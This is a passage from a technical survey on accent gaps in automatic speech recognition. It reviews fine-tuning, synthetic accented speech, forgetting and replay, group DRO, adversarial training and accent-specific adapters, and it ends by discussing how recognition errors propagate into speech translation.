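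Recordings of a particular accent can still help a model recognise that accent, and Yong and colleagues treat a model trained on the test accents as the best achievable result. A developer who knows which accents the users have should record those accents. Otherwise, short recordings of many speakers are a better choice than long recordings of a few.

### British accents and a bank's voice assistant

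In *Mind the Accent Gap*, researchers at the bank NatWest tried targeted fine-tuning on a system that has to act on what customers say. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and an LLM turns the transcript into a structured request for data, known as a tool call. The researchers built CavaBench, a test set of spoken financial questions. Ninety people each read at least 20 questions from a pool of 200, producing 2,919 usable recordings, just under four hours in total. The speakers described their accents in 76 ways, and the researchers sorted the speakers into four groups of roughly 20 to 26 people. One group, "Other British", combines Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands accents.

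Everyone recorded in a quiet place. Software then produced five degraded versions of the recordings, and the average WER across models rose with each:

| Condition | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echo | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Other people talking | 20.0% |
| Combined device and distance effects | 28.6% |

The researchers fine-tuned two NVIDIA models with about 600 million parameters each. Nemotron Streaming responds quickly because it transcribes speech as the customer talks, while Parakeet waits for the complete recording. The next table shows WER averaged over all six conditions.

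| Model | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English | All | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, original | 18.1% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 2.3 points |
| Nemotron, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 1.5 |
| Parakeet, original | 16.2% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 2.7 |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 16.7% | 16.5% | 1.7 |
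| Whisper Turbo | 14.9% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| Cohere | 14.5% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, complete recordings | 10.2% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 1.6 |

Fine-tuning Nemotron lowered WER for every group, and the group with the highest WER improved most. The max/min ratio, already small, fell from 1.13 to 1.10. Nemotron also outperformed Parakeet after fine-tuning, and its difference from Qwen3-ASR shrank from 7.1 points to 5.0. Parakeet's accent gap narrowed, but its average WER barely changed and its results for non-British speakers got slightly worse.

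The researchers also measured exact match, which counts a tool call as correct only if all five of its fields are right, including the time period and any filter. Fine-tuning raised Nemotron's exact match from 75.5% to 78.2% on clean recordings and from 66.5% to 67.9% over all conditions. Qwen3-ASR reached 80.7% and 73.7%. Models with a lower WER tended to have a higher exact match (correlation −0.93), but some errors did far more harm than others. Several models wrote "sixteen" or "six" for "60", so a customer asking about 60 days of spending would get an answer about the wrong period. When Qwen3-ASR received audio in one-second chunks with other people talking, its WER reached 49.8%, but exact match was still 67% because most of the extra words were filler.

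*Mind the Accent Gap* attributes the difference in robustness to training data rather than architecture. However, similar fine-tuning barely lowered Parakeet's average WER, which counts against that explanation. Scottish speakers had a lower WER than Southern English speakers in eight of the eleven configurations tested, so the results give little support to the idea that recognisers generally struggle with Scottish accents.

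Both CavaBench and the fine-tuning recordings are internal to the bank, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or check whether the two collections share speakers or questions. The fine-tuning recordings are also British-accented financial questions with telephone-like noise, so Nemotron may have improved because it learned the vocabulary or the noise, not only the accents. With so few speakers per group and no confidence intervals, a 0.8-point change in the gap could be due to chance.

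### Accent, style and subject

Accented recordings always come with a speaking style, a subject and a way of transcribing, and a model learns all of these together. Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, separated some of them by testing on several kinds of speech. He fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on 344 hours of interviews recorded across the southern United States between 1969 and 1983. For large-v3, the results were:

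| Test speech | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Other segments of the Southern interviews | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Southern speakers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 5.1% | 6.5% |

After fine-tuning, five of the six models got worse at transcribing Southerners reading aloud, which suggests that they had not mainly learned Southern vowels. Part of the improvement on interviews probably came from learning the transcribers' conventions. The original model left out "um" and changed "growed" to "grew", while the fine-tuned one kept both. This is more faithful to the speaker but has little to do with accent. Coats also divided the interviews by segment rather than by speaker, so the same voices could appear in training and testing.

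A collection with many accents can also be a poor match for the intended use. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) recorded an Australian, an Indian and a Chinese speaker discussing research papers. Fine-tuning Whisper on GLOBE, a large multi-accent collection of read English, raised WER on these discussions at all four model sizes, from 15.0% to 18.0% for Whisper small. Further fine-tuning on other parts of the discussions cut the small model's WER to 6.7%.

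GLOBE is less varied than its description suggests. Yong and colleagues note that US and England accents make up nearly 95% of it. The drop to 6.7% also overstates the improvement, because the training and test data share the same three speakers and technical vocabulary. Still, the experiment shows that training on data labelled "multi-accent" doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Making synthetic accented speech

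When few recordings of an accent exist, developers can use software to generate more. Text-to-speech turns written sentences into audio. Voice conversion keeps the words of an existing recording but changes the voice, and accent conversion changes the pronunciation. The developers already know the words, so nobody has to transcribe the result. In an early example, *Synthetic Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Klumpp, Chitkara and colleagues, 2023) converted native US English speech into accented pronunciation.

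Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, generated accented training data using only ten real recordings per accent, about 36 seconds of speech. They divided an American speaker's recordings into phonemes and measured each one's length, pitch and loudness. They then adjusted a text-to-speech model to imitate one Indian or Korean speaker, using the ten recordings. An LLM edited the phonemes to fit the accent, for example by changing the first sound of "will" to a v. The text-to-speech model read out the edited phonemes, and they paired the audio with the original sentence in its normal spelling. They fine-tuned a small wav2vec 2.0 recogniser on 500 of these pairs.

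They tested it on real recordings by three speakers of each accent. Averaged over the three, the WERs were:

| Accent | No fine-tuning | Synthetic, imitated voice only | Synthetic, with edited phonemes | Real accented speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 25.6% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Korean | 23.4% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 12.7% |

Synthetic speech improved recognition about two thirds as much as real speech did, but the accent edits contributed little of that improvement. When the researchers replaced phonemes at random, as often as the LLM had edited them, the recogniser did almost as well on Indian English and only modestly worse on Korean English. Whisper could hardly transcribe the random versions, with WERs of 47% and 93%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from exposure to varied pronunciation, whether or not it resembles the accent. Some of the rest may come from familiarity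 with the material, since the American source recordings and the accented test recordings use matching sentences.

The benefit also disappeared quickly as real recordings were added. With three real Indian recordings, adding 500 synthetic ones cut WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. Beyond about eight real recordings, or about 25 for Korean English, the mixture did worse than the real recordings alone. Eight recordings amount to about half a minute of speech, so even a small recording session may help more than a large synthetic set. A smaller share of synthetic speech might remain useful with more real recordings, but the researchers kept the number of synthetic recordings at 500.

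Air traffic control is a harder test, with radio noise, fast speech and many L2 accents. Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned Whisper small on 72 minutes of real recordings, which cut its WER from 63.3% to 22.7%. They then added different kinds of synthetic speech to the same recordings:

| Added synthetic speech | WER |
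|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| The same speech in other voices | 22.5% |
| Text-to-speech with a near-L1 accent and simulated radio sound | 21.7% |
| Synthetic L1 speech converted to L2 accents | 21.6% |
| L2 speech converted to an L1 accent | 25.9% |

Bagat and colleagues conclude that accent diversity matters more than speaker diversity, because adding new accents helped but adding new voices did not. This seems to contradict Yong and colleagues, who found that speaker count matters more. But the results for text-to-speech with a near-L1 accent were not statistically significantly different from those for the converted L2 accents, so the extra accents may not be what helped. The best improvement was only about one point.

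Neither experiment tested L1 speakers, so they don't show whether synthetic speech narrows the gap or how it affects performance for speakers of standard accents. An earlier Dutch study, *Mitigating bias against non-native accents* (2022), found that adding voice-converted speech reduced the bias against L2 speakers. Fine-tuning also reduced it, but worsened performance for L1 speakers.

### What synthetic speech leaves out

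Voice cloning copies the sound of a person's voice better than their accent. In *Singlish, Can or Not?*, Kukanov and Chai (2026) cloned the voices of colloquial Singapore English speakers with two text-to-speech models, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3. They used a model trained to distinguish English accents to compare each clone's accent with the speaker's real recording of the same sentence, with a score of 1 meaning identical. For speakers absent from the training data, Chatterbox scored 0.47 and CosyVoice 3 scored 0.52. After fine-tuning on 50 other Singaporean speakers, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.55.

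Cloned speech can also be too easy to recognise. A recogniser adapted to Singapore English had a WER of 21.1% on real recordings of those speakers and 13.7% on Chatterbox's clones. Fine-tuning Chatterbox raised the WER on its clones to 16.6%, which suggests that they had become more like real speech. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), human listeners also rated clones of accented speakers as more intelligible than the originals but less like them. Such clones give a recogniser few training examples of the pronunciations it most often gets wrong.

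Editing the phonemes does not fully solve the problem, because the text-to-speech model may not follow the edits. In an example from *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026), rules specify a British pronunciation of "latter", but the numbers that describe the speaker's voice can shift the first vowel and the ending back towards American ones.

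Quality checks can remove difficult speech as well. Bagat and colleagues discarded about 35% of their L2-accented audio because Whisper got more than half the words wrong. Much of it may have been garbled, but the filter would also reject strongly accented speech that a person could easily understand.

Real recordings also contain echo, noise and many different voices. *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?* (2026) found that adding room echo to synthetic speech, together with a small extra module, allowed a recogniser trained on a quarter as much real speech to match one trained entirely on real speech. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning* (2026), which studied Indian languages, found that WER fell as the number of cloned voices rose from one to ten, but that using more than ten helped little. Neither result concerns accents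 specifically.

### Accuracy lost on other accents

Fine-tuning a model on some accents changes weights it also uses for other speakers, so it can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) measured both the gain on the target accents and the effect on other speech. They fine-tuned all the weights of Whisper small on the six L2 accents in L2-ARCTIC, then tested it on new L2 speakers and on L1 speakers reading audiobooks.

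| Speakers | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (L2-ARCTIC) | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| L1 (LibriSpeech) | 5.8% | 7.9% |

The absolute gap fell from 8.0 points to 4.3, but more than half of that came from worse recognition of L1 speakers.

When the researchers left one of the six accents out of training, full fine-tuning worsened recognition of that accent. They also tested adapters, which are small added modules that leave the original weights unchanged. Adapters trained on the other five accents improved recognition of the missing one in every case except Hindi. Varied L2 speech can therefore improve recognition of an unfamiliar L2 accent, a possibility the speaker-count study did not test.

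A model taught one accent after another easily loses what it has learned. In *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026) trained a recogniser on US recordings from Common Voice, then on English, Australian, Indian and Scottish recordings in turn.

| Accent | US training only | Just after learning the accent | After all five | After all five, replaying 200 recordings | After all five, gated updates and 20 recordings |
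|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 15.4% | 15.4% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 15.9% |
| England | 12.7% | 10.2% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 10.4% |
| Australia | 13.4% | 8.9% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| India | 21.4% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Scotland | 13.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.9% |

For Indian speakers, WER was 21.4% when the model was trained only on US speech and 16.0% right after training on Indian speech. Training on Scottish speech then raised it to 22.2%, higher than with US speech alone.

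The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some earlier recordings into the new training. At each step, the model learns from a batch of new recordings and a batch of old ones, and training minimises

L = L_new + λ × L_old

where L_new and L_old measure the errors on each batch, and λ sets how much the old recordings count. In the table, replaying 200 recordings recovered very little. In a second experiment, replay worked much better. A recogniser trained on audiobooks went from a WER of 6.4% on them to 17.0% after adapting to other accents and microphones, but only to 7.6% with 200 replayed recordings. Its WER on the last set of Indian-accented recordings was 5.4% with replay and 4.9% without, a small price. Two hundred recordings probably represent audiobooks better than they represent the varied voices and equipment in Common Voice.

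Vander Eeckt and Van hamme's own method uses the old recordings to decide which changes to keep. After ordinary fine-tuning, it splits the change in each weight matrix into simple components:

ΔW = Σ g_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each s_i u_i v_iᵀ is one component of the change, and g_i is a gate between 0 and 1. A second round of training, on both new and old recordings, adjusts only the gates. A component that helps Scottish speakers but harms Indian speakers can then get a gate near 0. With only 20 stored recordings, this preserved most of the earlier gains but made results for Scottish speakers 0.4 points worse. A simpler method, averaging the weights from before and after each stage, used no stored recordings and kept the US WER at 15.9% and the Indian WER at 19.3%.

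The right amount of replay depends on how much the model has to retain. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a SpeechLLM that covered 28 languages and lost most of them after fine-tuning on Ukrainian. Replaying 1,000 recordings per language restored nearly all the earlier accuracy, while Ukrainian WER rose only from 16.3% to 17.6%. Anyone fine-tuning Whisper does not have OpenAI's original training data, so they have to replay recordings from public collections, which may lack some of the accents the model already handles well.

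Developers can also limit forgetting by stopping training early. *ValSub* (2025) uses a small, carefully chosen set of recordings from the original kind of speech to measure forgetting during training and decide when to stop. The choice of recordings is critical for accents, because if the set contains only American audiobooks, training can continue while recognition of Scottish or Nigerian speakers gets steadily worse.

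## Reducing the gap through training objectives and added modules

Developers can sometimes narrow an accent gap without new recordings by changing the training objective or adding modules to the model. Each recording has a loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct transcript a lower probability. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recordings, so an accent with nine times as many recordings as another has nine times as much influence on that average.

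Suppose accent A has 900 recordings and accent B has 100, and training could produce either of two models:

| | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss | Loss of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.151 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training selects Model 1 because its average loss is lower. Model 2 would halve the loss for B, but the small increase in loss for A, added up over 900 recordings, is larger than the total reduction for B.

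### Minimising the loss of the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the model whose worst-served group has the lowest loss:

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

L_g(θ) is the average loss for group g when the model has parameters θ. This objective would choose Model 2. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a practical way to train large networks with it. Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights of groups with high losses rise as training goes on:

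q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g) / Σ q_h × exp(η L_h), summed over all groups h

The model then learns from the weighted losses. Suppose both accents start with a weight of 0.5, the losses are those of Model 1, and the step size η is 1. A gets 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and B gets 0.5 × e^0.5 = 0.824. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.40 and 0.60. B's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than A's. If the losses never changed, B's weight would reach 0.98 after ten updates. Real step sizes are much smaller, so the shift is gradual.

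Group DRO can fail if the network memorises its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero and reweighting the groups has little effect. When Sagawa and colleagues tested it on celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they added a strong penalty that prevented memorisation, that group's accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training, though average accuracy was about two points lower with group DRO. A speech recogniser trained for too long on a few hours of accented speech could have the same problem.

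### Why a high loss can mislead in speech

Group DRO treats a high loss as a sign that the model performs poorly on a group, but in speech the loss also depends on how long and how noisy the recordings are. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the transcript's probability, so it tends to grow with length. If a model gives each correct word a probability of 0.9, a ten-word sentence has a loss of about 1.05 and a thirty-word sentence 3.16, although the model recognises both equally well. Noise can also keep a group's loss high however long the model trains, and Group DRO would then keep shifting weight from the other groups to that one.

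Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found this problem when they trained recognisers on sets of six languages. Spanish had many long recordings and therefore a high loss, so group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the languages with the fewest errors. Dividing the loss by length did not solve the problem. They instead compared batches of roughly equal duration and changed the update so that a group's weight grows more slowly once it is already large:

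q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g / (q_g + α)), then divide by the sum over all groups

With α = 0.1 and the losses of Model 1, the weights settle at 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A, because 0.50 / (0.9 + 0.1) and 0.10 / (0.1 + 0.1) both equal 0.5.

Across 14 combinations of languages, data and models, group DRO raised the average character error rate in all 14 and the error rate for the worst-served language in seven. The revised method lowered the error rate for the worst-served language in all 14. In the most striking case, the error rate for Cantonese was 97.2% with ordinary training, 102.9% with group DRO and 51.4% with the revised method.

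These groups were languages, which differ far more than accents do. Accents of English share a spelling system, so their losses should be easier to compare, but differences in microphones, noise and sentence length remain.

Group DRO can put all the weight on one group even when losses differ only slightly. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied group DRO to four prediction tasks during self-supervised pretraining. At one point in training, the four losses ranged only from 3.29 to 3.35, yet the task with the highest loss had all the weight. Adding a penalty for moving away from equal weights kept all four tasks in use. Average WER across five languages was 8.9% with equal weights, 9.1% with unpenalised group DRO and 8.4% with the best penalty.

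### Fairness objectives compared with plain fine-tuning

Swain and colleagues tested group DRO on accents in October 2025. They fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper and two of SeamlessM4T on EdAcc, the corpus of video calls between friends, dividing it into 26 accent groups. They trained lightweight adapters and compared plain fine-tuning, which minimises average loss, with three fairness objectives and a combination of all four:

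L = L_average + L_worst + 0.06 L_SD + 0.01 L_IRM

L_worst is the loss on the accent with the highest loss, as in group DRO. L_SD is the spectral decoupling term, which penalises large decoder output scores to discourage overconfident predictions. L_IRM is the invariant risk minimisation term, which adds a penalty if rescaling the model's output would improve results in one environment, such as a recording channel or group of speakers. A model that relies on the same cues in every environment should not need this rescaling.

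The first table shows the average WER with each objective:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.1% |
| Whisper medium | 61.1% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 28.2% |
| Whisper small | 67.8% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 30.3% |
| Whisper base | 65.5% | 38.7% | 44.3% | 48.9% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
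| Whisper tiny | 96.0% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 32.8% | 27.1% |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 36.3% | 29.0% |

The second shows the absolute gap, in percentage points, between the accents with the highest and lowest WERs:

| Model | No fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combined |
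|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 114.0 | 30.1 | 37.6 | 31.5 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 92.6 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 35.3 |
| Whisper small | 120.5 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| Whisper base | 103.6 | 47.9 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Whisper tiny | 124.0 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 57.8 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 52.7 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 48.6 | 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 42.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 48.7 | 29.0 |

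Swain and colleagues emphasise that the combined objective cut the average WER of Whisper large by 58.7%, from 58.3% to 24.1%. Plain fine-tuning accounted for 31.6 points of this 34.2-point reduction, and adding the fairness objectives accounted for the other 2.6. The fairness objectives did not narrow the accent gap, which was 30.1 points after plain fine-tuning and 30.8 with the combined objective.

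The combined objective had a lower average WER than plain fine-tuning for every Whisper model, but a narrower gap only for the medium one. Group DRO alone raised average WER for all five models and widened the gap for four. The fairness objectives worked better on SeamlessM4T. For its medium model, plain fine-tuning widened the gap from 42.5 to 50.8 points, while the combined objective narrowed it to 29.0 and had a much lower average WER. For the large model, spectral decoupling alone had a lower average WER and a narrower gap than the combined objective.

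The paper plots each accent's WER without listing the values, but the averages and gaps put limits on the highest WER of any accent group. With Whisper large, plain fine-tuning cut the highest WER from at least 114% to at most 56.8%. The upper limit is the average WER of 26.7% plus the 30.1-point gap, since the lowest WER cannot exceed the average. The same calculation gives at most 54.9% for the combined objective. Swain and colleagues report that the combined objective improved results for every accent with Whisper, and for all except Urdu and Indian English with SeamlessM4T. Romanian and Italian speakers differed by nearly 20 points, although their first languages are closely related.

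Even the gain from plain fine-tuning may be smaller than it appears. The best recogniser in EdAcc's first tests had an average WER of 19.7% without fine-tuning, which is lower than any average in the first table. Whisper large's starting WER of 58.3% is therefore probably due partly to settings, scoring or how the calls were split, and fine-tuning may have corrected some of those problems instead of improving the model's recognition of accented speech.

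Swain and colleagues also report only one result for each model and objective. In Ginjala and colleagues' audio compression experiments, the random seed alone explained most of the variation in accent gaps, so differences of a few points between objectives could disappear on retraining.

### Removing accent information

Another way to reduce the gap is to make the encoder represent the same words alike in every accent. Domain-adversarial training does this with an accent classifier. *Best of Both Worlds* (2021) describes three parts: an encoder, a decoder that writes the transcript, and a classifier that tries to identify the accent from the encoder's output. The classifier learns in the usual way, but the encoder receives the classifier's corrections with the sign reversed, which makes the accent harder to identify. *REDAT* (2020) gives the encoder's update as

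θ ← θ − α (∂L_R/∂θ − λ ∂L_C/∂θ)

L_R is the recognition loss, L_C is the classifier's loss, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly training discourages accent information. The minus sign before λ reverses the classifier's gradient. When λ = 0, the update reduces to ordinary training.

Domain adversarial training can use untranscribed accented recordings, because its accent classifier needs only accent labels. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition*, combined transcribed standard Mandarin with untranscribed recordings of three other Mandarin accents. The character error rate fell by up to 7.45% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 20% to about 18.5%.

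Removing accent information from the encoder risks removing information it needs to recognise words, since the same acoustic cue can signal an accent or a different vowel. In a test on seven accents, Parekh halved the accent component in one encoder layer. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served accents grew from 21.3 to 21.7 points. WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and fell by 0.1 points for US speakers. With 100 recordings per accent, changes this small could be due to chance, but they give no sign of a benefit. Parekh altered a model that was already trained, whereas adversarial training lets the rest of the network adjust. But when Herron and colleagues used adversarial training on self-supervised encoders, the bias between groups stayed about the same.

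Adversarial training can also be unstable. In *ROMPAR*, Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's Parakeet on parliamentary speeches from Romania and Moldova, and used adversarial training to try to remove information about dialect, age and gender. Word error rate rose from 15.75% to 20.15% when the adversarial terms had a constant weight, but fell to 14.88% when the weight decreased during training.

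The decrease had a surprisingly large effect, given that the formula lowers the weight only from 0.5 to about 0.34 with the stated batch size and 20 passes through the data. Avram and colleagues do not report WER separately for Romanian and Moldovan speakers, so it is unclear from their results whether the gap between the two groups narrowed.

Some variants remove accent cues more selectively. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes methods that focus on the parts of a recording that reveal the most about the speaker. In *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking*, Sameti, Harfi Moridani and colleagues (2025) blanked out the regions of the spectrogram that an accent classifier relied on, then added the masked recordings to the training data. Compared with fine-tuning Whisper tiny on audiobooks alone, this lowered WER from 26.1%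 to 23.4% on accented speech, from 29.3% to 26.7% on accents absent from training, and from 7.0% to 6.8% on audiobooks. However, the classifier's "standard" recordings were audiobooks, while most of its accented ones came from video calls, so it may have learned to recognise the type of recording as much as the accent.

In *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that requires no accent labels. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on L2-ARCTIC with an extra objective that pulls together the representations of the same sentence read by different speakers and pushes those of different sentences apart. On accents missing from the training data, average WER fell from 9.98% to 7.41%. But this test used mostly the same sentences as the training data, and the extra objective teaches the model to tell those sentences apart. On new sentences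 by new speakers with familiar accents, WER fell less, from 10.47% to 9.14%.

Another approach adjusts a trained model's representations while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimate the average shift between the representations of standard and accented speech in each encoder layer, then use it to bring the two closer without changing the model's weights.

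### Giving the model accent information

The opposite approach helps the model adjust to each accent. *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues, 2023) gave a recogniser a codebook of 50 learned vectors for each of five accents. Every encoder layer compares each moment of the recording with these vectors and adds a weighted mixture of them to its representation. During training, the accent label determines which codebook the model uses.

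When the speaker's accent is unknown, the decoder tries all five codebooks at once. As it decodes, it keeps only the most likely partial transcripts, each tied to one codebook. This takes 16% more time than ordinary decoding, while five separate full searches would take about five times as long.

Prabhu and colleagues trained models on about 100 hours of Common Voice and compared several methods on the five training accents and nine others. Singaporean speakers had the highest WER with every method in their table.

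| Method | Training accents | New accents | Scottish | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 23.7% | 13.4% | 34.7% |
| Adversarial training | 14.0% | 23.4% | 15.5% | 34.4% |
| Accent classification as an extra task | 14.1% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 34.2% |
| Codebooks | 13.6% | 22.9% | 9.7% | 33.7% |

With codebooks, WER fell for 13 of the 14 accents and stayed the same for Welsh. Yet the gap between the best- and worst-served accents grew from 21.4 to 24.0 points, because WER fell more for Scottish speakers, now the best served, than for Singaporean speakers, the worst served. A developer who looked only at that gap would reject a method that raised no group's WER. The Scottish test set is only about ten minutes long, so the size of the Scottish improvement is uncertain.

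The choice of codebook affects how accurately the model transcribes each accent. Australian speakers had a WER of 11.5% with their own codebook and 20.5% with the Canadian one, and New Zealanders had their lowest WER with the Australian one. But codebooks of fixed random vectors worked nearly as well as learned ones, with an overall WER of 18.3% against 18.2%. The vectors may therefore serve mainly as a label that identifies the accent for the rest of the network.

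With about 620 hours of training data, codebooks lowered WER on new accents from 13.5% to 12.9% but raised it on the training accents from 6.0% to 6.2%. *Improving Self-supervised Pre-training using Accent-Specific Codebooks* (2024) later added codebooks during pretraining, which requires accent labels at that stage too.

Adapters can also specialise in particular accents. A common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

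W′ = W + αBA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter contains 24,576, about 4% as many.

Bagat and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters in Whisper's encoder for each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC. When the accent is unknown, the model uses the average of the six sets, which adds no computing time. Using the average lowered WER for L2 speakers from 13.8% to 11.8%, while WER for L1 speakers reading audiobooks stayed at 5.8%, so the absolute gap fell from 8.0 to 6.0 points. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap further, but mostly by raising WER for L1 speakers.

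Knowing the accent improved the results further. The best mixture gave half the weight to the matching adapter and divided the rest among the other five. Using only the matching adapter was worse than averaging all six. Each adapter was trained on only three speakers, so the other five probably help cancel out the quirks of the matching adapter's speakers.

Accents can share pronunciation patterns, so Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, divided the adapters by type of sound instead. One handles vowels, another nasal consonants such as m and n, and four others the remaining consonants. For each moment of speech, a routing module picks two of the six. They tested a small recogniser on each L2-ARCTIC accent after training on the other five:

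| Method | Average WER | Vietnamese (highest) | Lowest accent | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17.9% | 29.2% | 9.3% | 20.0 points | 3.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.6% | 21.8% | 7.2% | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| One shared adapter | 11.4% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Six adapters by sound | 10.0% | 18.1% | 5.2% | 12.9 | 3.5 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary adaptation, as in the study by Swain and colleagues. WER for Vietnamese speakers fell by 11.1 points, of which 9.3 came from one shared adapter and 1.8 from the division by sound. It helped every accent, but the ratio rose because Korean speakers, who had the lowest WER, improved proportionally more.

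It is also unclear whether the adapters specialise by sound. A separate phoneme recogniser guides the routing during training, and it identified the type of sound correctly only 36% of the time on L2-ARCTIC.

### When accent labels are necessary

None of these methods requires users to state their accent, but many of them need accent labels for the training data:

| Method | Needed in training | Needed at use |
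|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Transcribed accented speech | Nothing extra |
| Group DRO and the combined objective | Transcripts and a group label for each recording | Nothing extra |
| Domain-adversarial training | Accent labels, with transcripts for only some recordings | Nothing extra |
| Contrastive training | The same sentences from several speakers | Nothing extra |
| Accent codebooks | Transcripts and accent labels | About 16% more decoding time |
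| Accent-specific adapters | Transcripts and accent labels | Nothing extra, though an accent label improves results |
| Adapters by type of sound | Transcripts and a phoneme recogniser | A small routing module |

When accent labels are coarse, group DRO can give too little weight to the speakers with the highest losses. Suppose a group labelled "British" contains 90 recordings from southern England with an average loss of 0.10 and ten from Glasgow with an average loss of 0.50. The group's average is 0.14, so if an "Indian" group has a loss of 0.20, group DRO shifts weight towards the Indian group, even though the Glasgow recordings have the highest loss. *REDAT* tries to reduce the problem of coarse labels in adversarial training by replacing the original labels with clusters found automatically in the recordings, or with soft labels that let a recording belong partly to several accents.

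## How accent gaps in speech translation arise and are measured

Speech translation systems produce a transcript only as an intermediate step, if at all. The same recognition error can ruin one translation and leave another intact, so an accent gap in word error rate (WER) does not show how large the gap in translation quality will be.

### One error, two translations

Suppose a Spanish speaker says in English "the farmer sold his sheep at the market yesterday", and a cascade system translates it into German. Spanish has one vowel where English has two different ones in "sheep" and "ship", so the speaker's vowel may fall between them, and the recogniser writes "ship". The translation model receives only this text, so it produces "Der Bauer hat gestern sein Schiff auf dem Markt verkauft" (the farmer sold his ship). Researchers call this error propagation. The German is fluent, so a reader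 who did not hear the speaker has little reason to suspect a recognition error.

The speaker then says "the farmer sheared forty sheep yesterday", and the recogniser again writes "ship". This time the translation model may still write "vierzig Schafe" (forty sheep), because "sheared" suggests an animal and "forty" needs a plural noun. The translation is then correct, even though the WER is higher than for the other sentence (17% against 11%).

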